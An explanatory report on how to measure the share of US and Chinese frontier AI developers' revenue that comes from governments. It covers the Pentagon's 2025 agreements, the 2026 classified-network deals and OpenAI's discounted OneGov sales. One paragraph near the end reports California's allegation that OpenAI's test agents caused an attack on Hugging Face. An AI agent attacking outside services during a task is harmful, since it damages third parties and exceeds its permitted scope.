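# Government Share of Frontier AI Developer Revenue in the United States and China

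## How government revenue is counted

Government share is the portion of a company's revenue that comes from public-sector customers. For developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, the figure matters because a state that provides much of a company's revenue may be able to influence the company by threatening to withdraw its business. A developer that earns half its revenue from one ministry has a much stronger financial reason to accept the ministry's terms than one that earns a hundredth, though the government may have other ways to punish a refusal. Anthropic tested this in 2026, when it refused terms that the US Department of Defense wanted.

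Four American developers are relevant here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models and sells them mostly to businesses. xAI makes the Grok models and belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company. Google makes the Gemini models and belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

Among the Chinese developers, Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. iFlytek began with speech recognition and now sells language models to schools, hospitals and courts. SenseTime began with face and image recognition. MiniMax, in Shanghai, is best known for consumer apps. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and publishes its models for anyone to download. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance develop models inside much larger internet businesses.

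The formula is short:

government share = G / R

G is a developer's revenue from public-sector customers over some period, and R is its total revenue over the same period. The public sector means government bodies at every level, from defence ministries to town councils, and the institutions they fund, such as public universities and hospitals. A developer that earned $10 billion in a year, including $300 million from public-sector customers, had a government share (G/R) of 3%.

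Outsiders rarely know the value of either letter. Private companies in the United States need not publish accounts, and OpenAI will probably stay private until 2027, when *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, puts its share offering. The public knows OpenAI's revenue from executives' remarks and leaks. Anthropic was in the same position until 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned Nasdaq listing. Alphabet and SpaceX publish accounts, but they combine revenue from models with revenue from everything else the group sells. SpaceX's revenue includes rocket launches for the US government, so the group's government share reveals little about Grok's.

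Several of the Chinese developers are publicly listed, so R is known for them. G is still difficult to determine because few companies separate government and private customers in their accounts. Under US accounting rules, a listed company must disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. The company does not have to disclose smaller customers. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long done military and intelligence work, reports its government business separately, so the research firm Technology Business Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* (2026) could give a government share for it, about 53.7% for 2025, or $2.4 billion.

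### From ceiling to revenue

Companies and newspapers usually report the ceiling of a government AI contract, which is the most the government may spend under it. The developer can receive far less.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion in 2025. On 1 July, a defence agency signs a three-year agreement with it, with a ceiling of $120 million. The agency may spend up to that amount but has not yet committed to spending any of it.

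Money becomes an obligation when the agency legally commits it to a particular piece of work. On the day of signing, the agency obligates $12 million for a prototype, which the developer will build in four equal stages. On 1 October it obligates another $12 million for a year of licences for its staff. Obligations now total $24 million, a fifth of the ceiling. For American contracts, obligations are often the best figure an outsider can check, because the US government publishes them in its spending database.

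By 31 December the agency has accepted one stage of the prototype, paid $3 million for it, and paid the licence bill in full. The developer has received $15 million in cash.

Recognised revenue is smaller still, because accountants record income only as the developer delivers what the customer bought. The finished prototype stage counts in full. Three months of the twelve-month licences have passed, so the 2025 accounts show $3 million of the licence money. The other $9 million is a liability, because the developer still owes the agency nine months of service. Recognised revenue from the contract is $6 million.

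| Quantity at 31 December 2025 | Amount | Divided by the year's revenue of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ceiling | $120 million | 12% |
| Obligations | $24 million | 2.4% |
| Payments | $15 million | 1.5% |
| Recognised revenue | $6 million | 0.6% |

Only the 0.6% figure is a government share of revenue. Using the ceiling gives a figure twenty times too high, and this contract is not unusual. The ceiling is always the largest amount, but the order of the lower rows can change. For example, when a customer pays in arrears, the developer records revenue before it receives cash. The developer may never receive the $96 million that the agency has not yet obligated, because the agency can let the agreement expire.

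### Revenue, run rate and annual recurring revenue

Total revenue, the denominator of the government share, is as hard to count as government revenue. Young AI companies usually cite their run rate instead of last year's revenue. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), carrying a Reuters story, defines the run rate as annual revenue extrapolated from the current pace of sales. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Before the prospectus came out, outsiders knew this formula only secondhand. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews attributed it in May 2026 to "a person familiar with the matter", in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted.

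A company's run rate equals its annual revenue when sales are flat and is higher when sales are growing. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025), which cites Reuters. Its run rate that December was roughly $5.5 billion.

Anthropic has grown faster, and the gap between its run rate and its annual revenue is wider. Its run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), nearly double its revenue of about $4.6 billion for the year. The $4.6 billion is the sum of two estimates. For the first, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), citing the amended prospectus, reported revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*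 (2026) put the increase over the same months of 2025 at about 1,200%, which implies about $2.6 billion for January to September 2025. For the second, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Ekonomist reported that this was 132% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about $2.0 billion for the last quarter of 2025.

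The choice of denominator can affect the government share more than any other factor. Each row below divides a hypothetical $100 million in annual public-sector payments to Anthropic by a different measure of the company's size.

| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | Apparent share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, calendar year 2025 | about $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
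| Revenue, year to 30 September 2026 | about $35 billion | 0.3% |
| July–September 2026 revenue, times four | $67.8 billion | 0.15% |
| Run rate, 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | 0.14% |
| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | 0.12% |

Most of the spread comes from growth between the dates, which is why G and R must cover the same period. But the run rate on 30 September is also twice the revenue for the year that ended that day, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that it rose by $10 billion in the following month alone. According to Ehsan's summary, Anthropic warns that the run rate has not been independently verified, that holidays can move it, and that it may include fees from customers the company later finds in breach of its usage policies.

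Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions and continuing contracts at a given date. It excludes one-off work such as on-premise deployment, the installation of a model on the customer's own computers, which many public bodies want, especially in China. A developer can earn a great deal from such projects and have little recurring revenue. Dividing its government income by its annual recurring revenue overstates the government share, because the project fees are included in the numerator but not the denominator. Companies also differ on whether to count usage fees as recurring, since these tend to continue from month to month even though the customer may not have committed to them. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists the amount of usage under contract among the things investors will want to know about Anthropic.

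The most common mistake in this field is to divide the multi-year ceiling of a contract by a company's one-year run rate. TBR divides the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon by the company's February 2026 run rate of $14 billion and gets 1.4%. For OpenAI, it divides a $200 million award by a rumoured run rate of $25 billion and gets 0.8%. TBR wanted only to show that a single award was small relative to the company, and a rough ratio is good enough for that. But the 1.4% is not Anthropic's government share, or an upper limit on it.

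The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon equals 1.4% of the company's $14 billion revenue run rate, but this percentage does not measure the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue. The agreement covered two years, so spending at an even pace would have brought in $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the run rate. The run rate, however, makes the share look too small, because Anthropic had not yet earned close to $14 billion in a year. Its revenue from July 2025 to March 2026 was about $8.2 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the entire ceiling in those nine months, the agreement would have supplied about 2.5% of revenue. At an even pace it would have supplied $75 million, or 0.9%, and at a tenth of that pace, 0.09%. Narrowing this range would require figures for obligations or recognised revenue.

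### Whose purchases count

Many public bodies buy a developer's models without signing a contract with the developer, either through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure or inside software from a contractor such as Palantir. In these channel sales, the developer's books may list Amazon or Palantir as the customer, which makes government revenue look commercial. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports from the prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but that wording may well leave out agencies that use Claude through a cloud partner. Analysts can also overcount government revenue. A defence contractor that uses Claude to maintain its payroll software is an ordinary business customer, and its whole bill should not be counted in G just because it does defence work.

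Sales through cloud providers also affect the size of R. If an agency pays a cloud provider $100 for a model and the provider keeps $20, the developer can report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross accounting) or $80 of revenue (net accounting). Two developers with identical government business could therefore show different government shares if they use different methods. Futurum Group argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's gross method inflated its headline figures relative to competitors that report net.

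In China, state-owned enterprises, which are companies that a government owns or controls, such as China Telecom, are harder to classify. Zhipu's customers include telecom operators, and there is a decent case for treating them as commercial buyers. An operator that wants a chatbot to handle its subscribers' complaints pays from its own income, compares bids, and wants from the product what a private operator would want. But the state chooses the operator's top managers, and it can press all of its enterprises at once to adopt or drop a supplier. The state's ability to steer a developer through these purchases depends on whether it could stop them for political reasons. It plainly could stop a ministry's purchases, and it probably could stop a state-owned enterprise's in a serious quarrel, though in ordinary years the enterprise's own commercial judgement is likely to decide.

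Counting state-owned enterprises as government can change the result a good deal. A Chinese developer with revenue of 500 million yuan might receive 150 million from ministries, city governments and public universities, and 100 million from state-owned enterprises. Its government share would be 30% without the enterprises and 50% with them. A writer who wants a stark contrast with the United States, which has few such enterprises, will be tempted to use the 50% figure. A state-owned telecom operator may also buy a model to install for a city government, which makes the sale a channel sale to the public sector as well.

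Government revenue can also come from foreign governments. A French ministry that pays for ChatGPT is a public-sector customer, but its payments give the US government no leverage over OpenAI. Palantir's government business also includes agencies outside the United States. A developer that earned 20% of its revenue from thirty governments might be harder for any one of them to steer than a developer that earned 10% from its home government.

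### Money that is not revenue

A state can also support a developer without buying anything from it. Accountants record research grants as other income or deduct them from costs. Money raised by selling shares is not revenue either, which excludes the $30 billion that, as TBR notes, Anthropic raised from investors in February 2026. Subsidised computing, such as the data-centre vouchers that some Chinese cities give AI companies, lowers a developer's costs but does not add to its revenue.

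Any of these may give a government influence, sometimes more than a purchase would. A state fund with a board seat learns of decisions before the company makes them, and a developer that trains its models on cheap public computing may have no alternative. But adding such money to G would distort the ratio, because R excludes it. A start-up with small sales and one large state investor could show a government share of several hundred per cent.

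Investment and sales can also increase each other. Ehsan observes that part of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as payments for cloud computing, so it is hard to tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment. If a state owned shares in a developer and state enterprises bought the developer's models, it would be similarly hard to tell how much of those sales depended on the state's investment.

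Government share also measures revenue rather than use. For example, OpenAI has offered ChatGPT to US agencies at $1 per agency for a year, which adds almost nothing to G no matter how many officials come to depend on it.

The following counting rule deals with these difficulties as far as the published figures allow:

- Government share is recognised revenue from the public sector divided by total recognised revenue, for the same company over the same period.
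- Contract ceilings, obligations, run rates and annual recurring revenue keep their own names and dates. A ratio that uses one of them is an illustration, and it does not count as a government share.
- Channel sales belong in G where a source identifies a public body as the user. Where some of these sales remain hidden, the known share is a minimum.
- Revenue from state-owned enterprises stands beside G as a separate figure.
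- Foreign governments belong in G, with the home government's part shown separately wherever the company discloses it.
- For a developer inside a larger group, the group's government share describes only the group.
- Grants, equity and subsidised computing stay out of both G and R, and count as separate evidence of influence.

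## The Pentagon's four agreements of up to $200 million

The $200 million that TBR divided by Anthropic's run rate comes from one of four agreements the US Department of Defense made in the summer of 2025. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to bring AI into the armed forces, signed with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. According to CDAO (2025), each company had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend up to $800 million on the four.

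Company and press announcements were often unclear about the $200 million ceiling. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) used the word "ceiling" in the text but not in the headline. *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* (Ticong, 2025) first reported $200 million in contracts for all four companies before explaining that the ceiling applied to each.

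All four are other transaction agreements, a contract form that lets an agency buy prototypes without following most of the usual procurement rules. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the July awards as "fixed amount" agreements, so the Pentagon pays agreed sums for agreed work instead of reimbursing the company's costs. The form suits software companies that have never sold to the military, because it exempts them from the accounting standards that many defence contractors must meet.

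The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco, alongside Anthropic and Google, but not xAI. The CDAO named xAI as a recipient the same day, and the notice lists only three awards from that office, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI signed. A search for "xAI" in contract databases will miss the award.

The details below come from the department's notices and from HigherGov, a commercial website that republishes federal contract records. HigherGov's pages on the four agreements are *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase.

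| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that signed | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | Anthropic PBC | Google Public Sector LLC | AIQ Phase LLC |
| Start date | 16 June 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 15 July 2025 |
| End date | 15 June 2027 | 14 July 2027 | 14 July 2027 | 14 July 2027 |
| Contract ceiling | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
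| Obligations on record | $1,999,999 | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 |
| Record last changed | 31 March 2026 | 15 August 2025 | 15 August 2025 | 15 August 2025 |

### One year or two

Reports differ on how long the agreements last. The department estimated in its notices that all four companies would finish their work in July 2026, about a year after signing. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* repeated that date, and TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* called OpenAI's award a one-year contract. But Anthropic announced its award as a two-year agreement.

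The contract records suggest that the agreements last two years. Since at least August 2025, the agreements with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase have had end dates in July 2027. OpenAI's originally ended on 15 June 2026, and the Pentagon later extended it by a year, so TechSpot was right about OpenAI at the time. The most likely explanation for the date in the July notices is that the Pentagon wanted the first prototypes by July 2026 and left another year for follow-up work.

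An agreement's length affects how its ceiling compares with annual revenue. A $200 million ceiling allows $200 million over one year, but an average of $100 million a year over two. OpenAI's average annual ceiling therefore halved when the Pentagon extended its agreement, although the total stayed the same.

### What the companies agreed to deliver

According to the notices, each company would develop prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's administrative work. OpenAI said the uses it had in mind included health care for service members, analysis of data on weapons programmes and other purchases, and cyber defence.

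Much more detail came out in September 2026, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public access to government records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, covering the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments.

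According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to give the Pentagon access to their best language models. They also agreed to provide a good deal of advice:

- briefings on how their models perform, on current and likely uses, and on where the technology is heading
- comments on the Pentagon's own strategy for adopting frontier AI
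- forecasts of the risks that the next generation of models might bring
- tabletop exercises, in which engineers and policy staff play through a military scenario with officials

Google was also to hold seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could share test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for future AI purchases.

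Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told The Intercept that the companies were far more integrated into military AI development than the public had understood. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in particular to the risk forecasts, because a company assessing the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest. Both criticisms rest on what the companies promised, and the paperwork does not show how many briefings and exercises took place or how good the prototypes were.

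The advice matters for influence even if it brings in little revenue. A company that comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy can influence what the Pentagon buys next, and one that receives briefings on military plans can build products to suit them. Each side therefore has a reason to keep the other content, and the government's share of revenue does not reflect that reason.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, which the government redacted. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed a version that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. That version also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, though this may mean little because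 it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements. Anthropic refused a similar extension unless the terms ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

A disputed clause in a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reported that OpenAI and the government had both signed a separate document on 6 February accepting the contents of P00003. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed contract,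 withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that the text was not the final version.

The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not disinterested, but it published the denials in full. The Pentagon evidently asked for models that would rarely refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed, because the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the February version.

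If OpenAI's account is correct, it turned down a Pentagon demand in early 2026 and kept its contract. Anthropic turned down different demands within weeks and faced a government ban. The two agreements had the same ceiling, so contract size cannot explain the different outcomes.

### The money obligated so far

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, or 1% of the $200 million ceiling. The four obligations total just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million. The public record contains almost nothing beyond these figures.

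Small initial obligations are normal. In the same notice as the three July awards, the Air Force announced a $419 million contract for running Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and obligated $301,308 of it. It obligated $15,000 on a $464 million contract for similar work at the same base. Agencies that buy through such contracts commit most of the money later, as they order the work. A 1% obligation in July 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how much the Pentagon planned to spend.

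OpenAI's record is more informative because the government updated it on 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the award and a month after OpenAI signed the version for classified networks. It lists obligations of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing, and a maximum value of the same amount. The $200 million figure appears only in the text of the award notice, which HigherGov reproduces on the same page.

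The Pentagon may have spent almost nothing beyond the first $2 million, in which case the ceiling was mostly aspirational. Two million dollars would pay for only a handful of engineers for a year, which seems too little for the long list of deliverables, though OpenAI may have been willing to work at a loss to gain a foothold in the military market. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have paid for the classified work through another agreement or kept the obligations out of public records. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. They are even less informative about Anthropic, Google and xAI, because the government last updated those records in August 2025 and they would not include any money committed since.

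Outsiders also have more trouble checking these agreements than ordinary contracts. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that other transaction agreements do not have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Most appeared instead in a federal procurement database, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting that database's website to one that requires an account to view the records. Poulson also reports that a security researcher inserted fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into official procurement databases. The recorded first obligations for the four AI agreements are probably accurate, because they match the department's notices to the dollar.

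The Pentagon also does business with these companies outside the four agreements. Poulson found a little-noticed $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI trained staff of US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, to use AI. That is 75% more than the Pentagon has obligated under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Anthropic's models supported Maven, a targeting and intelligence system run by Palantir, and money for that work may have reached Anthropic as a channel sale, outside its $200 million agreement. Total Pentagon spending on a developer could therefore exceed the spending under its agreement, and the agreement's ceiling does not limit that total.

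### The ceiling against revenue

The table extends the earlier comparison for Anthropic to more dates and to OpenAI. It divides $100 million, one year's portion of a two-year ceiling, by the best available measure of each company's size. The results show how large the agreements could have been relative to revenue if the Pentagon had spent every dollar, and under the counting rule set out earlier they are illustrations, not government shares.

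| Developer and date | Measure of size | Amount | $100 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, six months before its award | Run rate, December 2024 | $5.5 billion | 1.8% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Rumoured run rate used by TBR | $25 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, around its award | Average annual pace of revenue, January–September 2025 | about $3.5 billion | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Revenue for the calendar year | about $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
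| Anthropic, end of 2025 | Run rate | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Run rate | $19 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, 31 October 2026 | Run rate | about $81 billion | 0.12% |

The $3.5 billion is a full-year estimate that assumes Anthropic kept earning at the pace of the first nine months of 2025, when it earned $2.6 billion. The March 2026 figure comes from an investor who spoke to the Financial Times, whose report Poulson quotes.

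For OpenAI, using the one-year term that applied at signing would double the first percentage to 3.6% of sales. That is still a small share, but a chief executive would probably take some trouble to avoid losing it.

The later decline in Anthropic's percentages is due entirely to its growth, because every row uses the same $100 million. Its run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion in October 2026, so the percentage fell to a ninth of its earlier level. To keep its potential purchases at 1.1% of Anthropic's run rate, the Pentagon would have had to raise them to $900 million a year, more than twice the $400 million a year that the ceilings of all four agreements allowed together. The October row is hypothetical, since the Pentagon was by then replacing Anthropic's models.

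An agency could double its spending on Claude every year and still account for a shrinking share of Anthropic's revenue if other customers' spending grew faster.

Using the known obligations instead of the ceiling makes every figure a hundred times smaller. Spread over two years, the first $2 million comes to $1 million a year, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue run rate around the time of the award and about 0.001% of its run rate in October 2026. If these obligations were the only money, the agreement would have been financially insignificant to Anthropic even when it was signed.

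Only a rough order of magnitude is possible for Google and xAI. Google's parent, Alphabet, has revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year, so $100 million is a few hundredths of 1% of it. xAI was a much smaller business in 2025. If its model sales that year were in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a guess, $100 million a year could have been a tenth of them or more. The ceiling may therefore have mattered more to xAI than to any of the other three, at least before it became part of SpaceX. The $2 million that the Pentagon is known to have obligated would have been around 1% of xAI's model sales or less.

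### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, announced agreements with a larger group of eight companies to run AI on its classified networks. Some reports say seven companies signed because the morning's press release named only Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The department added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026), and Oracle (2026) confirmed its agreement in its own press release.

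The list includes three of the four companies from 2025, with xAI now part of SpaceX, but not Anthropic. It also includes the large cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Nvidia, which is best known for chips, and Reflection, a young AI company. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, according to Warren (2026), a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary to explain the agreements.

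At least two of the agreements were not entirely new. OpenAI had signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, and Warren cites an Axios report from the same week that xAI had reached a deal for classified systems. The May announcement may have combined existing arrangements with new ones. Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February and how xAI's earlier terms differed from those announced in May.

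The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the main published term, which is that the military may put the products to "lawful operational use". Oracle's release uses the phrase "lawful use". The limits therefore depend on existing law and how the department interprets it. Warren objects that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department already buys large commercial datasets that include information about Americans.

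OpenAI says its agreement goes further. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company published wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial brokers. It told The Intercept that the signed agreement also rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The Intercept reads the wording as still permitting whatever the government considers legal. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell which interpretation is right, or whether the other seven companies obtained similar limits.

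The department published no value for the May agreements. Warren complained in July that it had released no details about their breadth or substance beyond the lawful-use term. The department did report that more than 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, which shows that the military uses AI widely but not how much it pays.

The agreements also made it easier for the Pentagon to replace a supplier. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other companies. With several suppliers on the same networks, the Pentagon can move work away from one company and still have the technology,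 whether or not it provides a large part of that company's revenue.

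## OpenAI and its discounted sales to public agencies

OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, and it sells ChatGPT to civilian federal agencies, states, cities and public universities. It does not publish its total revenue from these customers, so outsiders have to estimate the government share of its revenue from prices, user counts and a few known contracts.

A share prospectus could give better figures. OpenAI filed one confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. US rules let a company keep its draft private until shortly before it starts marketing the shares. In early December OpenAI still had no date for its listing, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), and no public prospectus had appeared. Even a public prospectus may not state the government's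 share of revenue, because companies only have to disclose customers that account for at least 10% of revenue, and the US government almost certainly accounts for much less.

### OpenAI's total revenue

The press has already corrected one widely repeated figure for OpenAI's revenue. On 29 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* relied on one unnamed person and followed an earlier Axios story. Nine days later, Axios put the figure at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was still there at the end of November, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

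The $50 billion is a run rate, which OpenAI calculates by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. The company's actual revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That implies about $6.7 billion for the second quarter.

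OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, NTV reported, citing the technology news site The Information. The quarterly figures fit that total. If fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, a quarter of the flat run rate, first-quarter revenue must have been about $5.8 billion, which is reasonable for a company whose run rate had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. The $35 billion is a forecast, but it is the best available denominator for calculating the government share of 2026 revenue.

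### The OneGov offers

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, negotiates government-wide software discounts through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, to participating federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, regardless of size. The offer also included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models and some training, according to GSA (2025). If 400 agencies had signed up, OpenAI would have earned $400 in licence fees in total.

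A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit called this the steepest technology discount the GSA had ever negotiated. Anthropic agreed to the same price for Claude within days. A few weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at an event the company held for federal workers at Union Station in Washington. Google also had a OneGov offer for its Gemini models.

The $1 price ended on 30 September 2026. OpenAI's next agreement with the GSA runs for 27 months, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives the main terms:

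- Agencies pay no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month.
- They pay half the standard price for usage, which OpenAI meters in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
- They do not have to commit to any minimum spending.
- State, local and tribal governments get the same terms, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people.

According to GSA, agencies can order directly from OpenAI, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. An agency's licence bill was fixed under the $1 offer but now rises with its staff's use of ChatGPT, so federal use can start to produce noticeable revenue for OpenAI.

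On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with California at the same prices as in September, with no monthly fee per user, half-price usage and no minimum (*Expanding AI access for California's public servants*). California's agencies were already eligible under the September terms, so the agreement mostly gives them a listing in the state's own purchasing system. In July the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) announced a similar arrangement, with Claude at a 50% discount. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, reported that Anthropic offers other US governments 40% off.

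California signed the December agreement only weeks after its attorney general sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI's test agents caused a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that the company misled the public about its testing. The decisions to sue and to sign may have had little to do with each other, because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whose departments buy the software.

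### The claimed $1.4 billion of savings

The largest dollar figure attached to OneGov's AI offers, $1.4 billion, is an estimate of savings, not government spending on AI. The savings are the difference between the normal price and the price agencies paid, so suppliers never receive that money.

Sources also disagree about which products the $1.4 billion savings figure covers. NDTV Profit reported that 3.5 million federal employees had used ChatGPT, saving $1.4 billion. In its announcement, the GSA attributes the savings to its AI agreements in general, which it says widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* also describes the figure as covering AI tools generally.

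The GSA's wording is more believable. OpenAI says that "more than one million" government employees have access to ChatGPT through its existing agreements, and a company promoting its product would be unlikely to say one million if it could say 3.5 million. The savings figure also supports the GSA's wording, since $1.4 billion across 3.5 million people is $400 each, more than the $180 that a year of ChatGPT costs at the normal licence fee. The GSA may have added up several suppliers' products or used a higher list price.

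The saving probably overstates even what the government avoided paying. Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff takes ChatGPT for $1 when the licences would normally cost $1.8 million a year. Compared with the normal price, it saves $1,799,999. But if it would otherwise have bought only 500 licences, for $90,000, it saved about $90,000 and received 9,500 extra licences.

OpenAI's licence income under the $1 offer was close to zero. Counting the $1.4 billion as its revenue would put the apparent government share of its $50 billion run rate at 2.8%.

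### A high estimate for licence fees

A simple calculation shows how much licence fees could bring in if OpenAI charged for them. It takes the one million government employees who have access to ChatGPT and assumes that each has a licence at the normal price:

1,000,000 users × $15 × 12 months = $180 million a year

The table divides that amount by several measures of OpenAI's size. The August figure comes from Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

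| Measure of OpenAI's size | Amount | $180 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | 0.9% |
| Revenue expected for 2026 | about $35 billion | 0.5% |
| Run rate, August 2026 | over $40 billion | 0.45% |
| Run rate, end of September and end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.36% |
| September 2026 report, since corrected | nearly $70 billion | 0.26% |

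These percentages are illustrations, because OpenAI is not charging the fee. They overstate licence income, which should be near zero from agencies on the new terms until the end of 2028. If all 23 million eligible employees had licences at full price, the fees would total $4.1 billion a year, or about 8% of the $50 billion run rate.

The calculation leaves out usage charges, defence work, public universities and foreign governments. Some of these have published prices.

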